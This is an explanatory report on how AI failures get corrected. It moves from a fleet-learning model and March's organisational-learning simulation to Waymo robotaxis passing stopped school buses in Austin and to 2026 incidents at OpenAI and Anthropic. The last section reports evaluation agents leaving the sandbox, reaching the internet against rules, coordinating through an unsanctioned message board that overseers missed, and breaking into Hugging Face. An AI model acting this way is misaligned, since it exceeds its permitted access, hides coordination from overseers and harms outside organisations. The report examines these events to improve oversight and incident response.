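# Who learns when an AI system fails: developers, agents and the people who use them

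## Formal models of how fast a fleet of identical agents adapts

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with some independence, such as writing code or answering customers. When an agent causes an incident, the lasting lesson often goes into the next patch, policy or model of its developer, the organisation that built it, while the agent that failed keeps little or nothing. Learning from an incident here means a lasting change that makes the same kind of failure less likely, so a report or an apology alone doesn't count.

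An agent that learns nothing from its failures does little harm if someone else corrects it soon enough. How soon depends mainly on how often the failure recurs and how long a fix takes. The comparison below is this report's own illustration and uses round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements.

### Correction lag against failure rate

In this model, N copies of one agent do similar work and share one kind of failure. Each copy fails at random, on average λ times a day, and failures are counted over T days.

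Suppose each copy learns alone. After a failure, with probability p, it keeps a lesson that ends this kind of failure in that copy; otherwise it goes on as before. The chance that a copy is still unprotected after t days is then e^(−λpt), and adding up the failures of unprotected copies over the whole period gives an expected total of

N(1 − e^(−λpT)) / p

If a copy has probability p of learning a lasting lesson from each failure, it needs 1/p failures on average to learn it. Over a long enough period, the expected total number of failures across N copies therefore levels off at N/p, however high the failure rate.

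Now suppose the copies keep nothing and only the developer learns. Each attempted fix takes L days, from noticing the fault to rollout, and works with probability q. The developer needs 1/q attempts on average. The expected correction lag, the time from the first failure to a working fix in the running copies, is therefore L/q. Until the working fix arrives, the fleet goes on failing Nλ times a day, for a total of about

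NλL / q

This holds as long as L/q is well below T. With N = 1,000 copies, p = 0.8, q = 0.5, L = 30 days and T = 365 days, the developer needs two attempts on average, which take 60 days.

| Failures per copy per day (λ) | Only the developer learns | Each copy learns alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (one in 1,000 days) | 60 | 317 | 58 |
| 0.01 (one in 100 days) | 600 | 1,183 | 440 |
| 0.2 (one in 5 days) | 12,000 | 1,250 | 1,245 |

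The developer route is much better for rare failures, because most copies receive the fix before they have had a failure to learn from. For frequent failures it is worse by a factor of nearly ten. The two routes perform equally well when each copy fails about once every 48 days. The exponential term is almost zero near that point, so the break-even interval is roughly pL/q, here 0.8 × 60 days. If the developer cut L from 30 days to three, the break-even interval would fall to about five days. Copies that keep their own lessons while they wait for the developer's fix, shown in the last column, have the lowest value in every row.

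The fleet size N multiplies both totals, so it cancels from the comparison. A fleet of a million copies has the same 48-day crossing as a fleet of a thousand. The total harm from the lag does depend on fleet size. At λ = 0.01, a million copies would fail 600,000 times before the working fix arrived.

People at the point of use, where the agent does its work, can often reduce that harm without repairing the agent, by blocking a tool, closing a route or taking a task away from it. If such a local restriction removes 90% of the exposure during the lag, the 600 failures at λ = 0.01 fall to 60, and the 12,000 at λ = 0.2 fall to 1,200, slightly fewer than if every copy learned alone. At λ = 0.01, starting the restriction a week late leaves about 123 failures instead of 60. A restriction is not learning, since the agent is as faulty as before once it ends, but it does show adaptive capacity, the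 ability to change how a system works when events go beyond what it was prepared for. In this example it prevents more failures than a large improvement in the developer's repair time would. The failure count leaves out the good work that the agent would have done on the tasks it lost.

The simple formula also assumes that a correction reaches every running copy. If it reaches only a share R of them, the rest go on failing all year, and the total becomes Nλ(RL/q + (1 − R)T). With λ = 0.01 and a reach of 90%, the developer route gives 905 failures instead of 600. At a reach of about 81%, it does no better than copies that learn alone. A few deployers, the organisations that put the agent to work, can therefore undo much of the benefit of a quick fix by staying on an old version.

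### What breaks the calculation

Both formulas assume that the failure rate is constant, lessons never expire, fixes introduce no new faults and all failures are equally bad. Their weakest assumption is that the developer starts work almost at once.

If users report only a share ρ of failures and the developer acts after k reports, an average of k/ρ failures happen before work begins, in addition to the NλL/q that happen during it. With one failure in a hundred reported and a threshold of ten reports, that adds 1,000 failures to the 600, which makes the developer route worse than local learning at λ = 0.01. N does not cancel here, because the threshold adds the same number of failures whatever the size of the fleet, and therefore fewer per copy in a large fleet.

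The extreme case is a hazard that exists at only one site. If one copy fails every 100 days, it needs 1,000 days to produce ten reports, even if its users report every failure. The developer therefore doesn't start on a fix within the year, and any learning has to happen at the site. But an agent can't learn from a failure it doesn't notice. If p, the chance that an agent learns from a failure, falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the total number of failures under local learning at λ = 0.01 rises from 1,183 to about 3,060.

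Suppose the failures share an outside cause, such as a change in software that all the copies use, and each such event makes every copy fail at once, on average every 100 days. The expected total for local learning stays the same, because each copy's own failures follow the same pattern as before. The developer's total rises to about 1,550, because the event that first alerts the developer has already hit all 1,000 copies. If the shared cause is instead a defect in the weights of the agent's underlying model (the numbers that training sets and ordinary use leaves unchanged), a note that stops one form of the failure doesn't prevent the defect from producing another, and 0.8 is far too high a value for p.

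The lag L also depends on how many other faults are waiting for the same engineers. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026), a preprint on teams of people and AI agents, gives a standard example of a bottleneck, in which a team can draft four changes a day, review five and integrate nine. Doubling the drafting speed raises output only from four changes a day to five, because review becomes the limit. By the same reasoning, coding agents that write patches twice as fast may barely shorten a developer's L. A queue of different faults would lengthen it, whereas copies that learn alone do not have to wait for one another.

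### March's model of a shared code

All of this assumes that somebody will find the right lesson. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organisation theorist James March used a simulation to study where good lessons come from. He modelled an organisation in which individuals learn from a shared code of rules, norms and received beliefs, while the code learns from them.

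Reality in the model is a string of 30 independent facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Fifty individuals each hold a belief about every fact: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. Their beliefs start at random, so on average they know nothing, and the code starts at 0 throughout. In every period two things happen:

- Where the code holds an opinion that differs from an individual's, the individual adopts the code's belief with probability p₁. This is the speed of socialisation.
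- The code looks to those individuals who are right about more facts than it is. On each fact where it differs from their majority, it moves to the majority view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k. Here p₂ is the code's learning rate, and k is the number in that superior group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. With p₂ = 0.5 and k = 3, the chance of a change is 87.5%.

Nobody in the model observes reality directly. Knowledge grows only because the code imitates people who happen to be right more often, and people imitate the code, including its errors. March ran each setting 80 times and measured the share of reality that the code and the people had right.

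The beliefs of the code and the individuals always converge and then stop changing. Fast socialisation makes them converge sooner but leaves them with less knowledge on average. Individuals gain at first from copying a code with more correct beliefs than their own. But the code can learn only from people who differ from it, and fast copying removes those differences before the code has learned from them. Final knowledge is highest when the code learns quickly from individuals who adopt its beliefs slowly.

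In March's model, an organisation ends up knowing more when some members adopt the code with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.1 than when all members adopt it at the same average rate. The slow learners contribute most of the improvement along the way, but the fast learners get most of the benefit, so, as March points out, no individual has an obvious reason to be slow. Similarly, a deployer that keeps a slightly different version may help the fleet as a whole, but it bears the risk itself.

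The results are worse when the facts change. In one set of runs, each fact had a 2% chance of flipping in every period. Without new members, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because everyone had come to agree and nobody could notice that the agreed belief was out of date. When each individual had a 10% chance per period of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs, the code's knowledge stayed at a moderate level indefinitely. The newcomers helped by disagreeing, even though they knew less than the people they replaced.

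This result applies less directly to failures, because March compares mostly final knowledge, which doesn't reflect the time spent being wrong. The lag calculation counts only that time. An organisation that ends up knowing more because half its members ignored the rules for a long time may have had many accidents along the way.

### Adding machines that learn

In 2021, Timo Sturm and seven co-authors extended the model to organisations with both people and machine-learning systems. According to *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning of a human-machine hybrid* (Zhang, 2023), the machines in this version take in knowledge from humans, learn on their own and add the result to the organisation's shared knowledge. Humans can also adjust the machines, which Sturm and colleagues call reconfiguration.

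According to Sturm's (2023) summary of the results in *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, machine learners that start out capable reduce the need for humans to explore, so the humans can adopt the organisation's code faster without the usual loss. Human adjustment of the machines mostly helps, but where the machines are capable and the humans exploratory, more adjustment improves learning up to a point and then harms it. In a changing environment, the organisation needs humans who explore and a quick way to turn what the best-informed of them know into shared knowledge. Capable machines help more with this as the environment becomes more turbulent.

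Sturm concludes that an IT department cannot do the adjusting alone, because it takes people who understand the problem domain. For an agent in a hospital or a warehouse, most of those people work where the agent is used, and the developer may never meet them. Sturm's conclusion comes from simulated organisations, so the advice is reliable only to the extent that real organisations resemble them.

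Sturm also reports a real case at the asset manager Allianz Global Investors, where human traders worked alongside a trading system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever scores well. From February 2021, the traders saw the system's advice and the system learned from their trades. Across 3,797 trades, performance was higher after this exchange began than before (p = 0.007). The traders used a wider range of strategies than the system, which changed and diversified some of its advice after retraining on their trades. This is a before-and-after comparison at one firm, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that the variety in the traders' strategies helped the system.

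People and machines gain from each other because they approach the same problem differently, but as each adopts the other's insights, they are likely to grow alike and have less to gain from further exchange. Sturm leaves open how an organisation can keep the benefits of this exchange while preserving the differences that produce them. Xue, Zhang and Cao (2024) later extended the model to include trust between humans and machines. In *Multi-agent modelling and analysis of the knowledge learning of a human-machine hybrid*, they found that in turbulent conditions an appropriate level of trust helps people to integrate diverse knowledge.

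In the newest of these models, Wang simulated teams that include AI agents. The teams must choose between ways of organising their work and decide how much past evidence to keep. In a stable environment, keeping all of it was best. For one of the six decision rules tested, this raised the net value per task from 0.452 to 0.480 and cut the loss from picking an inferior arrangement from 0.029 to 0.002. When the ranking of the arrangements reversed, keeping all the evidence slowed the team down, because old results still supported a choice that was no longer right.

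Lessons can go stale, whether they sit in an agent's memory, as notes for later tasks, or in a system prompt, the standing instructions that thousands of copies load every day. The lag calculation doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a lesson stays true once learned. Wang also tested whether teams gain from replacing the procedure they use to evaluate changes, compared with a team that had the same trials and data. After a reversal, they gained if they kept all their evidence and lost if they discarded it each round. With an eight-round window of evidence, the effect was small and uncertain.

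### How far identical copies fit

In a fleet of agents, the code in March's model corresponds to the weights, system prompt and policies that the developer controls, and the individuals correspond to the running copies. *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) describes the code as the hub of a hub-and-spoke network, in which the individuals influence each other only through the hub. Copies without shared memory are connected in much the same way, through their developer.

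March's starting conditions fit a fleet of identical agents less well. His individuals begin with different, random beliefs, and the code learns from the best of them. Copies of one model begin with the same beliefs as the code, because their weights are part of the code. No copy has more accurate beliefs than the code, so the code has no superior group to learn from and March's model is at equilibrium before the first period. If reality shifts, accuracy drifts down to chance. Updating the weights does not help, because it amounts to socialising every copy at once with p₁ = 1. A new release does not have the effect of turnover either, because the new copies all have the same beliefs. These conclusions follow from March's rules, not from measurements of deployed agents.

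Real fleets are better off than that, for two reasons. First, the developer can do more than imitate the copies. It can examine a failure, test a fix and check whether it works in practice, which nobody in March's model can do. Second, copies with identical weights still have different histories. They meet different users, tools and tasks, their outputs involve some randomness, and those with agent memory gradually accumulate different notes. But the copies probably respond to these varied experiences in similar ways. If a new hazard defeats one copy, it will probably defeat most of the others in a similar way, and the developer may learn little from the thousandth report that it did not learn from the tenth. A thousand human drivers who met the same hazard would not all fail in the same way, and some would handle it well enough to be worth copying.

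For a related reason, agreement among copies is weak evidence. In a case with two reviewers, Wang shows that public records can look identical whether the two agree because they share a source of error or because one copied the other. Hiding the reviewers' judgments from each other stops the copying but doesn't correct an error they both already have. When two copies of one model check each other's work, their common weights are an obvious candidate for the source of a shared error. Models with different product names may also share errors, since models from different developers may have learned from overlapping data.

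For a known fault with a tested fix, the lag calculation is the better guide, and it favours releasing the fix quickly to every copy. March's result matters more when the fix is a guess. Suppose a failed fix also introduces a new fault, which causes 0.01 failures per copy per day until the next attempt 30 days later. With q = 0.5, the developer ships one failed fix on average before the one that works, and the expected total rises from 600 failures to 900. A staged rollout limits this increase. If the developer tries each fix on 100 copies for a week and withdraws the bad ones, a bad fix adds about seven failures instead of 300, while a good one reaches the other 900 copies a week late, which adds 63 failures. The trial helps only if someone monitors it closely enough to notice seven extra failures.

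## A case on the road: robotaxis and stopped school buses in Austin

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, runs a fleet much like the one in the lag calculation. Thousands of cars share one driving program, which the company can replace in all of them within two weeks. Waymo built the system and runs the cars, so it is both developer and deployer. During the 2025–26 school year, its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, while children were getting on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while a bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, so it is possible to follow the attempted correction almost week by week.

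### The autumn of 2025

The first public warning came from Atlanta. In September 2025 a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street, turned left around the front of it and drove past its extended stop arm, close to students who were getting off. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought there had probably been similar incidents.

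The Atlanta report led the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to review its bus footage. Its drivers had not reported any Waymos, but the cameras had repeatedly recorded them illegally passing buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district released video of 19 violations that occurred between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Some cars never stopped, some drove past the first stop arm and halted beside the bus, and others stopped briefly and then went around it, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

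The district mails each ticket to the vehicle's registered owner, here Waymo LLC. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo must have known about the violations because it paid every ticket on time. The payments show that the tickets reached someone at the company, though not necessarily an engineer.

Waymo explained one of the faults in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its cars have a feature that makes them clear the way for buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users are about to do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

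Waymo dates the first known event of this type to 22 September. Its engineers found the fault in October, an internal safety committee approved an out-of-schedule fix on 30 October, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The correction lag, from the first known event to the last update, was 56 days, and the reach was 100% because Waymo owns every affected car.

On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. On 20 November, the district's lawyers replied in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five of the 19 violations had happened since Waymo's letter. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district took the five as proof that the updates were not working. The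 five violations do show that Waymo's assurance was premature, but the last of them happened on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By then all of them had been running the new software for more than three weeks, so the recall only recorded a repair Waymo had already made.

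The recall also covered less than the news reports suggested. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September or later. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations therefore had another cause, or no cause that Waymo had identified. Austin's cameras caught the first violations in the opening week of school, weeks before most cars had the August release. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools count violations from as early as May 2025.

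### What happened after the fix

In December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours on tests, and the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said two or three more violations followed. Waymo described the session as collecting data on different light patterns and conditions. The violations after the recall filing fell on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, with another on 14 January. The last one reported from Austin, on 25 March 2026, became part of a federal investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally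 passing an Austin*.

These dates allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The number of school weeks is an estimate that leaves out holidays. The middle row includes a twentieth violation, which has no published date but which the district had reported by early December.

| Period | Violations in Austin | School weeks (estimate) | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
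| 15 November 2025 to 14 January 2026 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 15 January to 25 March 2026 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

The November fix had little visible effect on these numbers, but Austin's count is too small to tell whether it did nothing or fully corrected the one fault it was meant for. At the old rate, we would expect nine violations in six school weeks, and chance alone would give six or fewer about one time in five. If the fix removed 12 of every 19 violations and left the others, we would expect three or four, and six would be only mildly surprising.

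Violations clearly fell after mid-January. At the old rate, there would have been 13 or 14 in the next nine weeks, but there was one. It is hard to say what changed. Waymo cites "significant improvements" in how its cars behave around school buses, but has not described them. The December data may have helped the software recognise bus lights, Waymo may have changed how its staff assist the cars, or it may have sent fewer cars past buses.

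On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that most of the incidents it had identified came after the date of the remedy. In Austin most came before it, so NHTSA must be counting many incidents from other places, or incidents that never led to a ticket. The total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

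Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after all the cars had the fix. Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but this doesn't mean that it did nothing. The time since November 2025 is much longer than the time between the faulty release and the fix, and Waymo started service in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in early 2026.

Waymo responded to the query by saying it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If that is right, the period without citations includes the first months of the 2026–27 school year. The same months a year earlier brought 19 violations in Austin alone, and chance can't explain a drop from 19 to none. But this is the company's own statement, and citations depend on a camera or a witness. It also doesn't show whether the cars have become better at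 stopping for buses or now meet fewer of them.

The correction lag in this case depends on which failures count as the same kind. It was 56 days for the fault in the August release, but at least 218 days for passing a stopped school bus, whatever the cause, measured from the first day of school to the violation of 25 March. Engineers have good reason to count causes separately, since each needs its own repair, but the second figure is the one that matters for a child crossing the road.

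### The wrong answer on 12 January

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. It published a preliminary account of one violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two lanes each way. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers on the bus's side of the road then passed it.

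The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, an employee who advises the cars when the software can't settle something. Before the assistant answered, a fourth human driver went past. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

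The November fix could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped and stayed there until a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, rather than moving off to get out of the bus's way. Changing the training for all remote assistants would do more than retraining that one, and so would giving them a better view of the scene, if the view was the problem. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

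Waymo could also change the rule that lets a single "No" release the car. A wrong "No" can send a car past children who are crossing the road, which is far worse than the short delay caused by a wrong "Yes". Keeping the car stopped while its sensors register an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant replies, would protect against the next wrong answer as well as this one, but it would also leave some cars stuck behind things that only look like stop arms. Better recognition of bus signals would reduce the number of questions sent to assistants, which seems to have been the aim of the December session.

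Most of these changes are to Waymo as an organisation, in its software, its staff training or the rules that connect the two, and none is specific to the car on East Oltorf Street. NTSB has not determined the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far. The assistant's answer is established, but whether the answer, the question or the rule was the main failure is still open. In his post *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

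### The pause that Waymo refused

While Waymo worked on its software, the school district demanded in a letter of 20 November that the company stop driving in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Stopping during those hours required no new software. Four days later Topka (2025), an official at NHTSA, the federal regulator, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to.

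Waymo refused and, according to Pickford, disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017, and the district was left to repeat its request, which it did in January, and look into legal action.

Waymo defended its decision by saying it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, as reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It also said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. In January, its chief safety officer added that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States and that none of the violations had led to a collision.

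The first claim would justify the refusal if it were true. A rider who can't get a robotaxi may well take a car with a human driver, and if human drivers pass school buses more often, a pause would put children at greater risk. But Waymo did not publish the rates behind the claim, at least in these statements. Koopman, by contrast, estimated that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He called this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and his post doesn't show how he calculated it.

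The other claims don't settle whether the cars are safe around school buses. The 12-times figure covers injury crashes with pedestrians in general, and a car can have an excellent record on those and still handle one unusual type of stop badly. The absence of collisions is weaker evidence than it seems, because human drivers who illegally pass a school bus almost never hit anyone either. They commit an estimated 42 million such violations a year in the United States, according to a survey by school transport officials that Blad cites. NHTSA counts 36 children struck and killed by other vehicles near school buses from 2014 to 2023, which is fewer than four a year, or about one for every 12 million violations. We would therefore expect about 26 violations without a collision from almost any driver, even a careless one.

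A pause would have stopped service for a little over eight hours each school day. It would probably have prevented most of the later violations, including the one on 12 January, which fell within the morning hours, though it would not have improved the cars' driving. According to Koopman, Waymo could have taken milder steps by putting safety drivers in the cars or using the apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from them. He knew of no sign that the company had done either.

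Waymo does restrict its service in other cases. In 2026, after faults around construction zones on freeways, it limited freeway driving until it had found the causes, according to a later recall report on NHTSA's website. It began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to the freeways on 25 June. In Austin it evidently judged the risk too small to justify restricting service, and the people who disagreed had no say in the decision.

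The Atlanta school district told its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a scheduled stop, because the cars had not yet changed their behaviour.

### Do tickets teach human drivers?

Pickford complained that human drivers learn from a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning," as he told The Texas Tribune. The district had issued more than 7,000 tickets for passing its buses, 24 of them to Waymo by mid-January. He said about 98% of everyone who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second.

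The 98% sounds like strong evidence that tickets work. It could also come about if nobody learned anything, simply because tickets are rare. Suppose that a ticket has no effect on anyone, that all drivers are equally likely to get one, and that the average is m tickets per driver per semester. The share of ticketed drivers who get at least one more is then

(1 − e^(−m)(1 + m)) / (1 − e^(−m))

which is close to m/2 when m is small. With m = 0.04 it comes to 2.0%, so 98% of ticketed drivers would get no second ticket. An average of 0.04 and a total of 7,000 tickets imply a pool of 175,000 drivers. About 6,860 of them would get at least one ticket, and about 136 would get two or more. Austin has about a million residents, so 175,000 drivers who now and then meet a school bus is a believable number.

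The calculation doesn't prove that tickets are useless, because it assumes that all drivers are alike. Drivers who are careless or who follow a bus route every morning are more likely to be caught repeatedly. Suppose that a tenth of the 175,000 drivers commit half of the violations. About 5% of those who get one ticket would then get a second by chance alone. If the observed figure were still 2%, tickets would seem to have prevented more than half of the repeats. If there were more drivers, the repeat rate expected from chance would be lower. One can't tell whether the 98% figure reflects learning without knowing how many drivers there are and how much they differ.

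Other figures on repeat offenders have the same weakness. An article in School Transportation News puts the repeat rate among Austin's ticketed drivers at 1%. School Bus Fleet reports that fewer than 5% of citations in Westchester County, New York, involve repeat offenders. The two figures can't be compared directly because the Westchester figure is a share of citations, not drivers.

Hafezizadeh also argued that Austin used to have 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and, with cameras on the buses, now has a little over 7,000. That drop would be better evidence that tickets change behaviour. But the district mailed more than 6,700 citations between August and late autumn 2025, and at that pace it would pass 10,000 well before the end of the school year. The two sets of numbers probably count different things or cover different periods.

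The district could test its claim with the records it already has. A ticket arrives by post some time after the violation, and the driver doesn't know about it until then. If drivers learn from tickets, they should commit fewer violations per school day after the letter arrives than between the violation and the letter's arrival. The comparison would still be slightly imperfect, since some tickets go to an owner who wasn't driving.

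### One driver or many

Pickford's comparison treats Waymo as one person who received about 25 tickets and kept offending. It can do so because the district addresses tickets to a car's registered owner, which is Waymo LLC for every car. A delivery company with several hundred vans would also look like a repeat offender, even if none of its drivers had passed a stopped school bus more than once.

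Counting each car separately gives the opposite impression. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo had 200 cars in Austin and that 25 tickets were distributed among them at random. About 94% of the ticketed cars would have received only one. By the district's measure, the cars would seem to learn almost as well as people, even though they all ran the same unchanged software. Because the result depends so much on whether one counts the fleet as a single driver or each car separately, the statistic can't show whether the fleet learned.

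Everything that shares a lesson can be treated as one learner. Human drivers share very little of what they learn from a ticket, but Waymo's cars share a program, so a fault in it affects them all and one repair can reach them all. In this respect the fleet is one learner, and Pickford is right to expect a lesson from the first ticket to prevent the second, even when a different car commits the second violation. In the 12 January case, the mistake went through a remote assistant, so the learner also includes Waymo's staff and the rules they work under.

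An assessment of risk has to count the fleet as many drivers, because it meets many buses at once. A single human driver with 25 violations in a school year would be extraordinarily dangerous. Koopman suspects that such a person would have lost their licence, and he proposes something like a points system that would force a company to take its cars off the road after repeated violations. But a fleet that drove as much as ten thousand people would get hundreds of tickets even if it drove far more carefully than they do. A fixed limit on points would therefore penalise fleets for being large as well as for driving badly, unless it accounted for how much they drive.

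Waymo received 24 of the 7,000 tickets, or about one in 290. Its cars passed stopped buses less often than other traffic did only if they made up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin. Assuming 175,000 similar drivers, the two rates would be equal if the fleet met as many stopped buses as 600 of those drivers. If the fleet had 200 cars and each met only as many buses as one average driver, it would have done three times worse than people. If each car, on the road for most of the day, met as many as five average drivers, the fleet would have done better than people. Koopman's estimate of ten times worse is right only if the whole fleet met just as many buses as 60 drivers.

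Data on exposure would settle this. The most useful number is how many times a Waymo in Austin approached a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out, split by date and software version. Waymo's driving logs should contain most of these encounters, since the company counts thousands of them a week nationally. The district would need to add the times and places at which its buses extended their stop arms, to help identify buses that the cars failed to recognise. The data should also include a separate count of encounters in which the car consulted a remote assistant, and the share of those in which the assistant answered wrongly.

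A fair comparison with human drivers also requires knowing how many of them stopped. The bus cameras are meant to catch drivers who didn't, but a sample of the footage, or traffic counts on the same streets at the same hours, would give a reasonable estimate. The comparison should also account for the type of road, because passing a bus from the far lane of a wide road is a different mistake from swerving around one on a narrow street.

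The same data would show whether Waymo's cars became better at stopping in early 2026 or just encountered fewer buses. If the cars encountered as many stopped buses in February as in October and passed almost none, the fleet learned. If they encountered far fewer, Waymo may in effect have adopted part of the pause it had refused.

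## Two laboratory investigations of 2026: what OpenAI and Anthropic changed after their agents broke into outside systems

Waymo has not published the driving logs needed to tell whether its cars learned to stop for school buses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had fuller records of their own agents' failures because they keep transcripts of test runs, including the reasoning that a model writes out between actions. In the summer of 2026, both companies discovered that their agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

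In such an evaluation, the developer gives an agent a practice target to break into and measures how far it gets. The developer's public products have safety classifiers, separate models that check what an agent does and can block it. The developer runs the evaluation without them, because they would block the attempt. The target should sit in a sandbox, a group of computers sealed off from the internet. At both companies, the agents still reached the internet. This section focuses more on how long each company took to notice and whether its later models behave better, and less on how the agents got out.

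### Eight weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI built the agents, ran them and used their results, so everyone who could notice, repair or stop the failure worked for the same company. One would expect a short correction lag. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server |
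| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using this channel, and sees agents reach the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails under the agents' activity, staff open a security incident and close the routes they know of |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
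| 8 July | Agents have internet access and a new channel |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads staff to the agents, and a day later to the link with Hugging Face |
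| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings |

The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared their findings through the unsanctioned channel before the leaders of OpenAI's incident response knew it existed.

OpenAI blocked the evaluation altogether on 20 July, 69 days after the first note. Somebody at the company knew of the problem for about 55 of those days. The repair of 5 July failed within about a day of the restart. The block worked, but it was a restriction and did not change the agents.

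Even the restriction took time to reach every copy. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work with that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version and shut it down.

### Why the warning did not spread

One OpenAI team noticed the channel in late May. On 27 June, on-call staff also found it and worked out that agents in an evaluation were using a server as a message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the board or recognize the significance of what agents were doing on it. The company said in August that it was still reviewing the practices that led to this.

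OpenAI puts part of the blame on its categories, because this behaviour doesn't fit neatly into a traditional safety or security incident. Recognising it can take people from several specialist teams. Each group probably saw something fairly ordinary in its own work. Researchers who train agents often see them do odd things, and a security officer who traces hostile-looking traffic to a test of hacking skills may well conclude that the test is working. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published what they thought. Together, the two observations would have shown that agents had been using such channels for at least a month, in training as well as in evaluations.

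The responders on 5 July dealt with a narrower problem, a compromised server. They removed exposed credentials, blocked the routes they had found and rebuilt the server, which wiped the channel as a side effect. That would have been a sensible response to an outside attacker, but these attackers were OpenAI's own agents, and the company was about to let them back in with the same weights and tasks.

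The evaluation's tasks contributed to the problem. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel during the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that they were more likely to join in when they could do more reasoning.

OpenAI's new rules would most clearly change the decision of 27 June. Staff now get an automatic page when monitoring finds dangerous behaviour, and for the most severe alerts they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was true, so if somebody had rated it that severe, staff could not have let the run continue under the new rule just because nothing seemed badly wrong. OpenAI is also writing down which teams must take part in a response and who may approve a restart, which was the decision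 that went wrong on 7 July.

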